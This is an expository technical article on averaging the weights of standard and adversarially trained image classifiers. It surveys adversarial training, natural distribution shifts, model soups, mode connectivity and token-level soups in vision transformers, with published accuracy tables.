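# Averaging the weights of standard and adversarially trained models: effects on adversarial and natural-shift robustness

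## Adversarial attacks, natural shifts and averaged weights

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a label, such as "lemon", to a picture. The label depends on the network's weights, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Weight averaging merges several networks of the same design into one by averaging their corresponding weights. Since 2022, researchers have tried averaging a standard model, trained only on unmodified images, with a robust model, trained on images that an attacker has altered to cause mistakes. The standard model is more accurate on ordinary photographs, while the robust model keeps much of its accuracy under attack. If the averaged model works as a classifier, its user can shift the balance between these two strengths by changing one number, without retraining.

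Studies of weight-averaged models report several kinds of accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of test images a network labels correctly when the images are unmodified and come from the same source as the training images. Adversarial accuracy, which most papers call robust accuracy, is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker alters every image. Accuracy on natural shifts is measured on test images that differ from the training images in ways no attacker chose, such as new photographs, drawings, or images with fog or blur.

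### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that causes a network to misclassify it. A threat model states which changes the attacker may make, usually by setting a limit, ε, on the size of the perturbation as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of their absolute sizes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most common threat model is ℓ∞ with ε = 4/255. Image files store the red, green and blue intensity of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, so this attacker may change each value by up to 4. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses that limit for both training and testing. Croce, Rebuffi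 and colleagues (2023) note in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts* that a model trained against attacks in one norm remains vulnerable to attacks in another.

Adversarial training builds the attacker into the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem. For a training set of N images it reads:

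$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_j\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{\theta}(x_j+\delta_j),\,y_j\big)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights, x_j the j-th image and y_j its correct label. The perturbation δ_j is the attacker's change to that image, and its size in the chosen norm may not exceed ε. The network f_θ makes a prediction from the altered image, and the loss ℓ grows as that prediction gets worse. The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the permitted change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average over all N images. If ε is zero, the formula reduces to standard training.

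Adversarial training approximates the inner problem because it can't be solved exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method computes how the loss responds to each pixel value and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of this kind and returns the image to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. Training then updates the weights on the perturbed images as it would on ordinary ones.

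Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which led them to conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better. Because this evidence doesn't prove the conjecture, adversarial accuracy measured with any particular attack is an upper limit that a stronger attack may lower.

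*Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal, 2022) reports results for a standard and an adversarially trained ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 86 million weights that processes an image as a grid of small patches. The standard model reached 82.64% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a PGD attack with 40 steps. The adversarially trained model reached 56.19% under the same attack and 54.15% against a mixture of stronger attacks. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points here, to 76.88%.

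The loss of clean accuracy is often larger. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet models with standard models of the same architecture and found that the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on clean images. The most robust of the 30 labelled 78.80% of clean images correctly and 62.12% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks. Bunzel took the standard models' accuracies from published papers and model libraries, so differences in training recipe may account for part of the gap. None of the 30 robust models is newer than 2024.

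### Natural shifts and the ImageNet variants

Researchers define natural shifts differently. Croce and colleagues include every non-adversarial change, even artificial corruptions. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) use "natural" only for unaltered photographs and class artificial changes of contrast or brightness as synthetic. The broader definition suits comparisons of standard and robust models because the usual tests include a set of corrupted images.

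That suite consists of eight test sets, the ImageNet variants. The ImageNet validation set serves as the unshifted reference. ReaL contains the same photographs with revised labels, so any difference between the two comes from the labelling. ImageNet-V2 reproduces the test set with new photographs. ImageNet-A covers 200 of the classes and contains photographs that a ResNet-50, an older standard network, misclassified. These photographs are unmodified, so when *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-A as a "natural adversarial" test set, "adversarial" refers only to their difficulty.

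The remaining sets depart further from ordinary photographs. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 sketches for each of the 1,000 classes, which keep the object's shape but lose most of its colour and texture. Conflict Stimuli has 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and are labelled by shape. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, including pixelation and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity.

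Rebuffi and colleagues tested their separately trained standard and robust ViT-B/16 on all eight:

| Test set | Contents | Standard model | Robust model | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original validation photographs | 82.64% | 76.88% | −5.8 |
| ReaL | Same photographs, new labels | 87.33% | 83.91% | −3.4 |
| V2 | New photographs | 71.42% | 64.81% | −6.6 |
| A | Photographs a ResNet-50 misclassified | 28.03% | 12.35% | −15.7 |
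| R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 47.94% | 55.76% | +7.8 |
| Sketch | Sketches | 34.43% | 40.11% | +5.7 |
| Conflict Stimuli | Shape of one object, texture of another | 30.47% | 59.45% | +29.0 |
| C | Corrupted photographs | 64.45% | 55.44% | −9.0 |
| Mean | | 55.84% | 56.09% | +0.3 |

Among the natural shifts, adversarial training raised accuracy where colour and texture are missing, altered or misleading, and lowered it on every set made of photographs. The loss on ImageNet-V2 is barely larger than the loss on ImageNet, so most of it may reflect the same drop in clean accuracy. The losses on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C are much larger. The loss on ImageNet-C may be surprising, since corruptions and adversarial perturbations both alter the pixels of a photograph. Kireev and colleagues found in 2021, on smaller datasets, that adversarial training can help against corruptions,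 but only when the experimenter tunes the threat model for that purpose.

A common explanation for the gain on Conflict Stimuli is that standard networks depend heavily on texture and robust networks more on shape. Croce and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for their results on that set. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the claim about standard networks in its title, at least for convolutional networks, the older family that includes ResNet-50. The networks in the table are transformers, so that argument applies to them only indirectly.

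The nearly equal means do not show these differences, and they depend on the choice of test sets. Without Conflict Stimuli, the standard model leads by 59.5% to 55.6%. If one instead drops ImageNet and ReaL because their photographs are not shifted, the robust model leads by 48.0% to 46.1%. The individual figures also come without any estimate of how much they would vary between training runs. Croce and colleagues print the same two rows a year later, but they reuse the measurements rather than replicate them. The missing estimate hardly matters for a gap of 29 points, but a quarter-point difference between two means is too small to rank the models.

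### Model soups and the mixing weight

Since each model wins on some of these sets, a network between the two might offer a useful compromise. The general recipe is the model soup, a name from Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*. In the notation of Croce and colleagues, a soup of n networks has the weights

$$\theta^{w}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta^{i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i=1$$

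where θ^i is the complete list of weights of network i and w_i is the share of that network in the soup. Because the shares sum to 1, a weight that has the same value in all the networks keeps that value.

For one standard and one robust model, a single number is enough:

$$\theta_{\beta}=\beta\,\theta_{\text{standard}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{robust}}$$

The mixing weight β is the standard model's share in the average. At β = 1 the soup is the standard model, and at β = 0 it is the robust model. If a weight is 0.2 in the standard model and 0.6 in the robust model, its value in the soup at β = 0.75 is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.3. The same calculation applies to every other weight.

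Values of β between 0 and 1 interpolate between the models. Values outside that range extrapolate along the same line past one of the models, which gives the other model a negative share. With β = 1.05, the weight in the example becomes 0.18, which is slightly further from the robust model's weight than the standard model's weight is.

A soup is a single network, so running it takes no more computation than running either of the two networks it averages. An ensemble instead passes each image through all its networks and averages their outputs. However, averaging weights does not guarantee a working classifier. The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, and the average of two networks trained from unrelated random starting points usually does no better than guessing.

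Where averaging works, varying β produces a series of models with different clean and adversarial accuracies. The frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on another. The two ViT-B/16 networks already form a frontier, since the standard one is more accurate on clean images and the robust one is more accurate under attack. A third model with 75% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy would not be on the frontier, because the robust model is better on both measures, but one with 80% clean and 50% adversarial accuracy would extend it.

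### Weight averaging before adversarial soups

The immediate forerunners of these mixtures addressed a problem with CLIP rather than adversarial attacks. CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions from the web. It can classify images "zero-shot", without training on the classes in question, by comparing an image with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picking the closest match. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific dataset, makes CLIP more accurate on that dataset but often less accurate on shifted images.

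In 2021, Wortsman and colleagues proposed WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the zero-shot model and its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning all the weights of their largest CLIP model on ImageNet raised accuracy there from 76.6% to 86.2%, but lowered mean accuracy on five shifted sets from 73.4% to 68.6%. The five sets were V2, R, Sketch, A and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. The equal average of the two models scored 86.8% on ImageNet and a mean of 76.9% on the shifted sets, and it beat both models on ImageNet and on each of the five. Choosing the best proportion after seeing the results, separately for each of the two measures, would have added at most half a percentage point.

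The gains extended to six other shifts, covering satellite images, wildlife cameras, reproductions of the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 and video frames. The equal average improved on the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points under these shifts and lost at most 0.3 points on the unshifted data. The method also reduced the dependence on training settings. Two learning rates that produced ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart could produce accuracies as much as 8 points apart under shift.

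If fine-tuning changes only the last layer of the network, averaging the weights is mathematically identical to averaging the outputs. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model tends to be more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, so each has more influence where it is usually the better model. This partly explains why averaging the weights works. When fine-tuning changes all the layers, the two kinds of averaging are no longer identical, and Wortsman and colleagues left open exactly why averaging the weights succeeds.

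A year later, *Model soups* applied weight averaging to the many models that practitioners fine-tune while searching for good hyperparameters. Practitioners usually keep only the best model. A uniform soup averages the weights of all of them. A greedy soup starts with the model that is most accurate on held-out images, then tries adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the soup's held-out accuracy does not fall.

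Among 72 runs of a small CLIP model, the best reached 80.38% on ImageNet and 47.83% on the same five shifted sets. The uniform soup was slightly worse on ImageNet, at 79.97%, but clearly better under shift, at 51.45%. Runs with high learning rates were the main obstacle to averaging, because accuracy can collapse at weights between those of such a run and another. The greedy soup kept only five runs and beat the best single run on both measures, with 81.03% and 50.75%. A greedily chosen ensemble was more accurate than the greedy soup on ImageNet, at 81.90%, but less accurate under shift, at 49.44%, and it needed a separate pass through every member.

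The soup's advantage shrank for ViT-G/14, a far larger and more accurate model. A greedy soup of 14 out of 58 runs reached 90.94% on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the single run with the best held-out accuracy. On the shifted sets, the soup reached 85.02% and the single run 84.38%. Gains were also smaller for a model with less varied pre-training data. Unlike ensembles, soups did not make the networks' confidence scores more reliable.

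In both studies, averaging improved accuracy without increasing the computation needed to run the model, but neither study included an adversarially robust model. Croce and colleagues point out that the models in the 2022 soups were all trained for the same task, classifying unmodified images correctly. WiSE-FT did combine models trained with two different objectives, but neither objective involved adversarial attacks. Standard and robust models minimise different losses, and the robust model's loss includes a search for worst-case perturbations, so the earlier results did not guarantee that averaging the two would work well.

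## When the weights of two networks can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two good classifiers with the same architecture can produce a useless network. Averaging depends on the weights in each position having similar functions in both networks, and training from separate random starting points does not ensure this.

### Why separately trained networks fail

The hidden units of a network, also called neurons, have no natural order within a layer. Each unit computes one output from the numbers it receives from the previous layer and passes it to the next. If two units in a layer swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function, although its weights are listed in a different order.

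A network with one input x and two hidden units shows what this does to an average. Each unit applies the function relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The network computes

$$\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(-x)=x$$

The two-unit network that computes x has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes both lists to −1 and 1, and the network still computes x. Averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks gives all zeros, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

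Other proportions fail less completely. If the original network has the share β, the incoming and outgoing weights of the mixture are c and −c, where c = 2β − 1, and the mixture computes

$$c\,\mathrm{relu}(cx)-c\,\mathrm{relu}(-cx)=c^2x=(2\beta-1)^2x$$

A mixture of 90% and 10% therefore computes 0.64x. Both of the original networks are exactly right, and every mixture between them is wrong.

The same symmetry exists in large networks. For a network with one hidden layer, let W₁ contain the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing weights and σ the function that each unit applies. A permutation matrix P, which reorders the units, leaves the output unchanged:

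$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

This holds because σ acts on each unit separately, so the outgoing weights can undo the reordering. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the identity for networks with many layers, where each hidden layer has its own permutation. A layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, and two independent training runs will almost never arrive at the same one.

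Two networks may also be hard to average, apart from the order of their units, because they have learned different features and some units in one have no counterpart in the other. This is a particular concern for a standard and a robust model, since they are trained on different objectives.

### A test on a standard and a robust transformer

Rebuffi and colleagues tried the average directly on their separately trained standard and robust ViT-B/16. They lowered the mixing weight β from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.1 and measured adversarial accuracy with the 40-step PGD attack:

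| β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard model) | 82.64% | 0.00% |
| 0.9 | 78.56% | 0.01% |
| 0.8 | 43.25% | 0.14% |
| 0.7 | 1.72% | 0.09% |
| 0.6 | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 0.16% | 0.00% |
| 0.3 | 0.21% | 0.00% |
| 0.2 | 1.38% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 28.72% | 8.56% |
| 0 (robust model) | 76.88% | 56.19% |

The soups in the middle of the range are barely better than random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time with 1,000 classes. A barrier is a stretch of the path between two networks where accuracy falls well below that of both ends. Here the barrier in clean accuracy covers most of the path.

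Soups close to either original model are no more useful. At β = 0.1, mixing a small share of the standard model into the robust model lowers clean and adversarial accuracy by about 48 points each. At β = 0.9, the soup's clean accuracy is only 4 points below the standard model's, but it is barely more robust.

The test used only one pair of networks, but a collapse this large is unlikely to be peculiar to that pair. Rebuffi and colleagues didn't try to match the networks' neurons before averaging, so the test can't show whether the order of the units or differences in learned features caused the collapse.

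### Fine-tuning both ends from one robust model

Two models that begin as copies of the same trained network are much easier to average. Fine-tuning adjusts weights that already work, so a unit tends to keep its position and much of its function. Croce and colleagues rely on this correspondence between the models' units to combine models trained with different losses.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a convolutional network against attacks in one norm for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), then fine-tuned copies of it for 10 epochs against attacks in the other norms. They did this with each of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 as the starting norm. In every case, the soups' robustness shifted smoothly from one norm to another as the proportions changed.

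Their ImageNet experiments started from a ViT-B/16 adversarially trained for 300 epochs in the ℓ∞ norm. Copies of this model were then fine-tuned for a third of an epoch, one epoch or three epochs. Fine-tuning one set of copies on unmodified images turned them into standard models. Averaging the weights of such a copy with those of the robust original gave a smooth trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy, whereas Rebuffi and colleagues had seen a collapse in the same architecture. Averaging also worked without the original, between a copy fine-tuned to be robust to ℓ2 attacks and one fine-tuned to be robust to ℓ1 attacks.

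Longer fine-tuning generally gave better soups, because the fine-tuned model became better at its own task. To test natural shifts, Croce and colleagues fine-tuned a standard copy for 100 epochs, a third as long as the original training. The single soup with the best average over the ImageNet variants had similar positive shares of this copy and the ℓ∞-robust original, and it labelled 82.49% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly. That soup could also include two other fine-tuned models, so it isn't a clean test of the pair, but it suggests that starting from the same model matters more than fine-tuning so briefly that the weights hardly move.

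The starting model also matters. Brief fine-tuning can turn a robust model into a standard one, or into a model that is robust in a different norm. Croce and colleagues, citing earlier work by Croce and Hein, report that brief fine-tuning "does not work well" from a standard model. It therefore takes less computation to do the long adversarial training first and the short standard training afterwards. Someone who has only a standard model can't use brief fine-tuning to avoid most of the computation of adversarial training.

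This asymmetry concerns how much training it takes to produce the two models being averaged. A few epochs of adversarial training are presumably too few to make a standard model robust, and averaging gains little unless one of the models is robust. Averaging might still work if longer adversarial fine-tuning did make a standard model robust. WiSE-FT, for example, successfully averages a standard starting model with its fine-tuned version, although neither model is adversarially trained.

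### Sharing weights during training

Rebuffi and colleagues found another remedy in 2022. They trained the standard and robust versions together as one network. The two versions share nearly all their weights, but a small group of weights, called an adapter, has one set of values for clean images and another for attacked images. Making a soup then means mixing only the two sets of adapter values.

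In Rebuffi and colleagues' main design, the adapter is a list of 768 numbers in a network of 86 million weights. They also tested adapters with about 38,000, 151,000 and 591,000 weights, located in different parts of the network, and the soups worked equally well. Even the largest of these adapters is less than 0.7% of the network, so we can't tell from these tests how many weights can differ before averaging fails. The soups of Croce and colleagues show that the models don't have to share all their other weights, because fine-tuning could change every weight in the models they averaged.

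Weight sharing removes the problem in the two-unit example, because a shared unit has the same position in both versions. This alone doesn't guarantee that averaging two adapter settings will give a working classifier. The two lists of 768 numbers are nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.14), so the soups' success can't be explained by the lists being almost equal. Rebuffi and colleagues describe the link between sharing and successful averaging as an intuition and say they have no theory to support it.

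Sharing every weight does not work either. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 on clean and attacked images without any adapter, it reached 82.37% clean accuracy but 0% adversarial accuracy. A small difference between the weights used for clean and attacked images was enough to preserve robustness.

### Curved paths between separate networks

Both remedies require planning before or during training. If the two networks already exist and have nothing in common, the straight line between them may cross a barrier that a curved path can avoid. Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that curves with nearly constant loss often connect independently trained networks, a property known as mode connectivity. A common choice is the quadratic Bézier curve:

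$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\,\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

The end models θ₁ and θ₂ stay fixed, and training finds the bend ω, which is a third complete set of weights. Each training step picks a random t, builds the network φ(t), measures its loss on some images and adjusts ω to lower that loss. If ω is exactly halfway between θ₁ and θ₂, the curve becomes the straight line, and its points are ordinary soups.

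At t = 0.5, ω supplies half of the mixture. A network on a trained curve therefore combines the two existing models with ω, which takes additional training to find. After that, one can choose any t without retraining, just as one can choose β in a soup.

In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) used these curves to compare clean and adversarial loss. Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, connected three pairs of VGG networks (an older convolutional design): two standard models, two robust models, and one of each. They trained each curve for 100 epochs on clean images and attacked nine networks along it with ℓ∞ PGD at ε = 8/255.

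A path between two networks can preserve clean accuracy but lose robustness. None of the curves had a barrier in clean loss, but adversarial loss peaked between the standard and the robust model. Between the two robust models, the networks on the curve were less robust than either end. On CIFAR-100, adversarial loss again peaked between a standard and a robust model, while clean loss had no barrier.

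Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause in the way the loss changes around each image. For a small perturbation δ, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

where g contains the slopes of the loss with respect to the pixel values and H, the input Hessian, describes how those slopes change. Two networks can have the same loss at x while the loss climbs much faster around x in one of them. Along the curves, adversarial loss correlated strongly with the largest eigenvalue of H, which measures the sharpest upward curvature.

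They also offer a proof that the two quantities should move together when clean loss is constant along the path. The proof assumes that the size of g is constant too, which doesn't follow from constant clean loss, because two models can have equal loss at an image but different slopes there. The correlation is still a useful observation, but the proof doesn't fully explain it.

Zhao and colleagues then trained the curves on attacked images. This removed the barrier in adversarial loss between two robust models and between two standard models, but not between a standard and a robust model. They concluded that a mixed pair always has a barrier. They described the barrier on their first curves as geometric evidence for the "no free lunch" hypothesis, which holds that adversarial robustness always involves a trade-off.

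That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Zhao and colleagues judged a path to be free of a barrier if adversarial loss stayed nearly constant and the attack success rate stayed flat along it. No path from a standard to a robust model can pass that test, because the two models differ greatly in robustness. A better test would be whether adversarial loss rises above its level at the standard model. Their search also covered only one family of curves between separately trained networks. The soups of Croce and colleagues show a gradual change between a standard and a robust model that share a starting point.

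### Matching neurons

Tatro and colleagues tested how much of the barrier comes from the order of the units. They ran the same training images through both networks and recorded how strongly each unit responded. In each layer, they correlated the responses of every unit in one network with those of every unit in the other, and found the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. Reordering the second network's units to match doesn't change what the network computes. In the two-unit example, this procedure would pair each unit with its exact copy and undo the swap.

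Matching improved the curves between standard models. For GoogLeNet, a relatively wide convolutional network, the lowest accuracy along the curve on CIFAR-100 rose from 69.8% to 72.9%, while the models at the ends of the curve averaged 73.2%. Tatro and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that matching tightens an upper bound on the average loss along the path. A lower upper bound doesn't ensure a lower loss, so the measured improvement is better evidence that matching helps.

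They then connected pairs of robust models on CIFAR-100 with curves trained on attacked images. Without matching, these curves had barriers in clean and adversarial accuracy. Matching eliminated or greatly reduced the clean barrier and substantially reduced the adversarial one. For ResNet32, a small residual network, the midpoint of the matched curve had higher clean accuracy than the end models by 5.3 points and higher adversarial accuracy by 1.3 points. Part of that gain may come from the additional training of ω.

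The results without matching differ from those of Zhao and colleagues, who found no barrier between two robust models after training the curve on attacked images. The two studies used different architectures, which may explain the disagreement. The training procedure can also matter. Tatro and colleagues had to stop training the GoogLeNet curves after roughly 20 epochs because the curves were overfitting. Both studies still found adversarially trained paths with no large barrier between robust models, so the barriers on other paths don't show that robust models are inherently isolated from one another.

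Tatro and colleagues did not connect a standard model to a robust one. Their method can reorder one network's neurons to match the other's, but it can't create a counterpart for a feature that only one network has learned. Matching would therefore help a mixed pair only to the extent that standard and robust models learn similar features.

### Training the path against several attacks

Later work on robust curves has mostly used end models that resist different attacks. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, connected two residual networks on CIFAR-10, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255 and the other against ℓ2 attacks with ε = 1. A curve trained on clean images had low accuracy under both attacks, in line with Zhao and colleagues' earlier result for pairs of robust models.

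Wang and colleagues then trained the bend in the curve against both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. At each step, the attack tries a move in each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss more. After 50 epochs, the best network on the curve had at least 48.19% accuracy under either attack. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks for 200 epochs reached 49.03% under ℓ∞ attacks but 29.66% under ℓ2 attacks. Training the curve for 100 or 150 epochs made accuracy vary more smoothly along it but hardly improved the accuracy of its best network.

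When the bend of such a curve is trained, a common starting point for the end models seems to save time without much effect on the result. In a longer procedure that covered ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, Wang and colleagues replaced some separately trained end models with copies of an ℓ∞-robust network, which they retrained for five epochs against another norm. The best final network reached 46.10% accuracy under the attack it resisted least, compared with 46.21% when the ends were trained separately.

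In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) connect an ℓ1-robust model and an ℓ∞-robust model with a curve and use several networks along it instead of choosing one. They train the curve between the two models against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. On CIFAR-100, networks near each end best resisted the attack that end was robust to, while robustness to ℓ2 attacks peaked at two intermediate points. The curve therefore contains several useful compromises, and the best one depends on the attack.

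To reduce computation, Zhang and Wang update only part of ω. Before training the curve, they calculate the gradient of the loss for each weight, select the weights with the largest squared gradients, and freeze the rest. They prove that freezing weights worsens the training objective by an amount limited by how far full training would have moved them. Those distances aren't known in advance, so they use the initial gradients as a practical substitute.

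Zhang and Wang then turn selected points on the curve into a mixture-of-experts network, which holds several versions of some layers and uses a router to choose one version for each input. The network's "union" accuracy is the share of images on which it resists the attacks in all three norms. This accuracy was 2.37 points higher than the strongest competing method's on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points higher on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet. The gain doesn't come from the curve alone, because they also fine-tuned the extracted experts and the routers.

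Both studies show that training can find a good path between models robust to different attacks. Neither used a standard model as an endpoint, so they don't show whether the same method would work between a standard model and a robust one.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, presented by Tran, Trinh and colleagues at NeurIPS in December 2025, studies straight paths of low loss between mixture-of-experts networks. It summarises earlier findings that such paths can connect independently trained networks once their neurons are put in matching order. Those findings make it plausible that matching could raise the clean accuracy of the failed ViT-B/16 soups, but the curves of Zhao and colleagues show that low clean loss along a path doesn't guarantee robustness. The direct test would be to match the neurons of a separately trained standard and robust model and then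 repeat the averaging, which neither Rebuffi and colleagues nor Tatro and colleagues did.

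## Clean and adversarial accuracy between a standard and a robust model

Averaging works for both the adapters of Rebuffi and colleagues and the fine-tuned copies of Croce and colleagues. The more detailed measurements come from the design in which the standard and robust versions differ in only 768 weights. As the average moves from the robust version toward the standard one, adversarial accuracy falls slowly at first and then very quickly around the middle.

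### One transformer with two classification tokens

The design builds on AdvProp, a method that Xie and colleagues published in 2019. AdvProp trains one convolutional network on both clean and attacked images, but gives each type of image its own batch normalisation layers. Each layer rescales the numbers passing through it using their mean and spread over a batch of images, then applies a learned scale and offset. Xie and colleagues argued that clean and attacked images need separate layers because their means and spreads differ.

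Rebuffi and colleagues tested this explanation on a ResNet-50. When clean and attacked images shared whole batch normalisation layers, adversarial accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. When they shared the means and spreads but had separate scales and offsets, adversarial accuracy was above 34%, as high as with fully separate layers. Networks with two other kinds of normalisation, which don't use batch averages, also lost their robustness unless the scales and offsets were separate. The network therefore needs some separate weights for each type of image, but not separate batch statistics.

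In a vision transformer, those weights can be very few. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into 196 patches and represents each as a token, a list of 768 numbers. It adds a classification token that starts with the same learned values for every image. Each layer then updates every token using information from the others. Rebuffi and colleagues gave the network two sets of starting values for the classification token, one for clean images and one for attacked images. In their version of the transformer, the final classifier averages only the patch tokens. The choice of classification token can therefore change the predicted label only by changing how the network processes the patches.

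Training minimises a weighted sum of a standard loss and an adversarial loss, which they call the co-training loss. For an image x with label y, it is

$$\alpha\,\ell\big(f_{\psi,\,\phi_{\text{clean}}}(x),\,y\big)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_{\psi,\,\phi_{\text{adv}}}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here ψ stands for the shared weights, and φ_clean and φ_adv are the two classification tokens. The network first classifies the unmodified image using φ_clean. PGD then attacks the same image while the network uses φ_adv, and the network classifies the result. Both losses update the shared weights, but each token is updated only by its own loss. The clean loss has weight α, so α = 1 gives standard training and α = 0 gives adversarial training. After training, the network runs in "clean mode" with φ_clean or in "robust mode" with φ_adv.

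Attacks were limited to ε = 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and the training attack took only two PGD steps to save computation. With α = 0.5, increasing this to five steps raised the robust mode's adversarial accuracy only from 49.87% to 50.27%. One-step attacks were less reliable. In the first version of their paper, Rebuffi and colleagues reported that two such attacks left the robust mode with no robustness and lowered the clean mode's accuracy to about 81%, which is worse than standard training. With smaller steps, the same two attacks gave 48.49% and 47.76% adversarial accuracy.

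Rebuffi and colleagues varied the size of the training perturbations to see when co-training without separate tokens loses its robustness. Robustness collapsed during training at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, and persisted only at 0.5/255. They did not explain why separate tokens, which add 768 weights, prevent the collapse.

### Choosing the weight of the clean loss

Rebuffi and colleagues trained networks with values of α across the whole range. As they lowered α from 1 to 0.4, the accuracy of both modes improved, so giving more weight to attacked images helped even on clean ones. Below 0.4, clean accuracy fell and adversarial accuracy continued to rise:

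| α | Clean accuracy (clean mode) | Adversarial accuracy (robust mode, 40-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83.76% | 52.19% |
| 0.3 | 83.46% | 53.73% |
| 0.2 | 83.19% | 55.46% |
| 0.1 | 82.38% | 56.09% |
| 0 (adversarial training only) | 76.88% | 56.19% |

At α = 0.4, the clean mode was 1.12 points more accurate than a separately trained standard model. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, saying that training on attacked images makes the shared weights rely less on patterns that fit the training set but don't generalise. The effect depends on the strength of the attack. When they trained a smaller transformer on seven other datasets, including CIFAR-10 and street-view house numbers, perturbations of 1/255 raised clean accuracy on all seven, but perturbations of 8/255 lowered it on two.

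At intermediate α, the clean and robust modes share a representation that is more than a blend of those learned by standard and adversarial training. Rebuffi and colleagues inspected the filters that first process each patch and found circle and star patterns at α = 0.4 and 0.6 that neither kind of training had produced on its own.

In every row of the table except the last, the two accuracies come from different classifiers. At α = 0.4, the clean mode has 83.76% clean accuracy and 0.02% adversarial accuracy, while the robust mode has 78.25% and 52.19%. To get both 83.76% on clean images and 52.19% on attacked ones, the user would have to know which images an attacker had altered. A soup of the two tokens removes the need to choose a mode for each image.

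### Accuracy along the mixing weight

A token soup leaves ψ unchanged and averages only the two tokens, with β as the share of φ_clean. Rebuffi and colleagues measured both accuracies in steps of 0.1 for the network trained with α = 0.4. The last column gives a simple standard of comparison, calculated from the accuracies of the two modes:

| β | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Chord at the same clean accuracy |
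|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (robust mode) | 78.25% | 52.19% | 52.2% |
| 0.1 | 78.63% | 51.73% | 48.6% |
| 0.2 | 79.14% | 50.79% | 43.8% |
| 0.3 | 79.74% | 48.88% | 38.1% |
| 0.4 | 80.50% | 44.91% | 30.9% |
| 0.5 | 81.49% | 33.01% | 21.5% |
| 0.6 | 82.38% | 11.65% | 13.1% |
| 0.7 | 83.05% | 2.16% | 6.7% |
| 0.8 | 83.54% | 0.34% | 2.1% |
| 0.9 | 83.69% | 0.06% | 0.7% |
| 1 (clean mode) | 83.76% | 0.02% | 0.0% |

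There is no accuracy barrier between the robust and standard models. Clean accuracy rises at every step from the robust model to the standard one, and adversarial accuracy never falls below the standard model's.

The chord is the straight line between the scores of the two modes. A user can reach any point on it without averaging weights, by picking a mode at random for each image. If the probability of picking the clean mode is p, the expected accuracies are

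$$\text{clean}=78.25+5.51\,p,\qquad \text{adversarial}=52.19-52.17\,p$$

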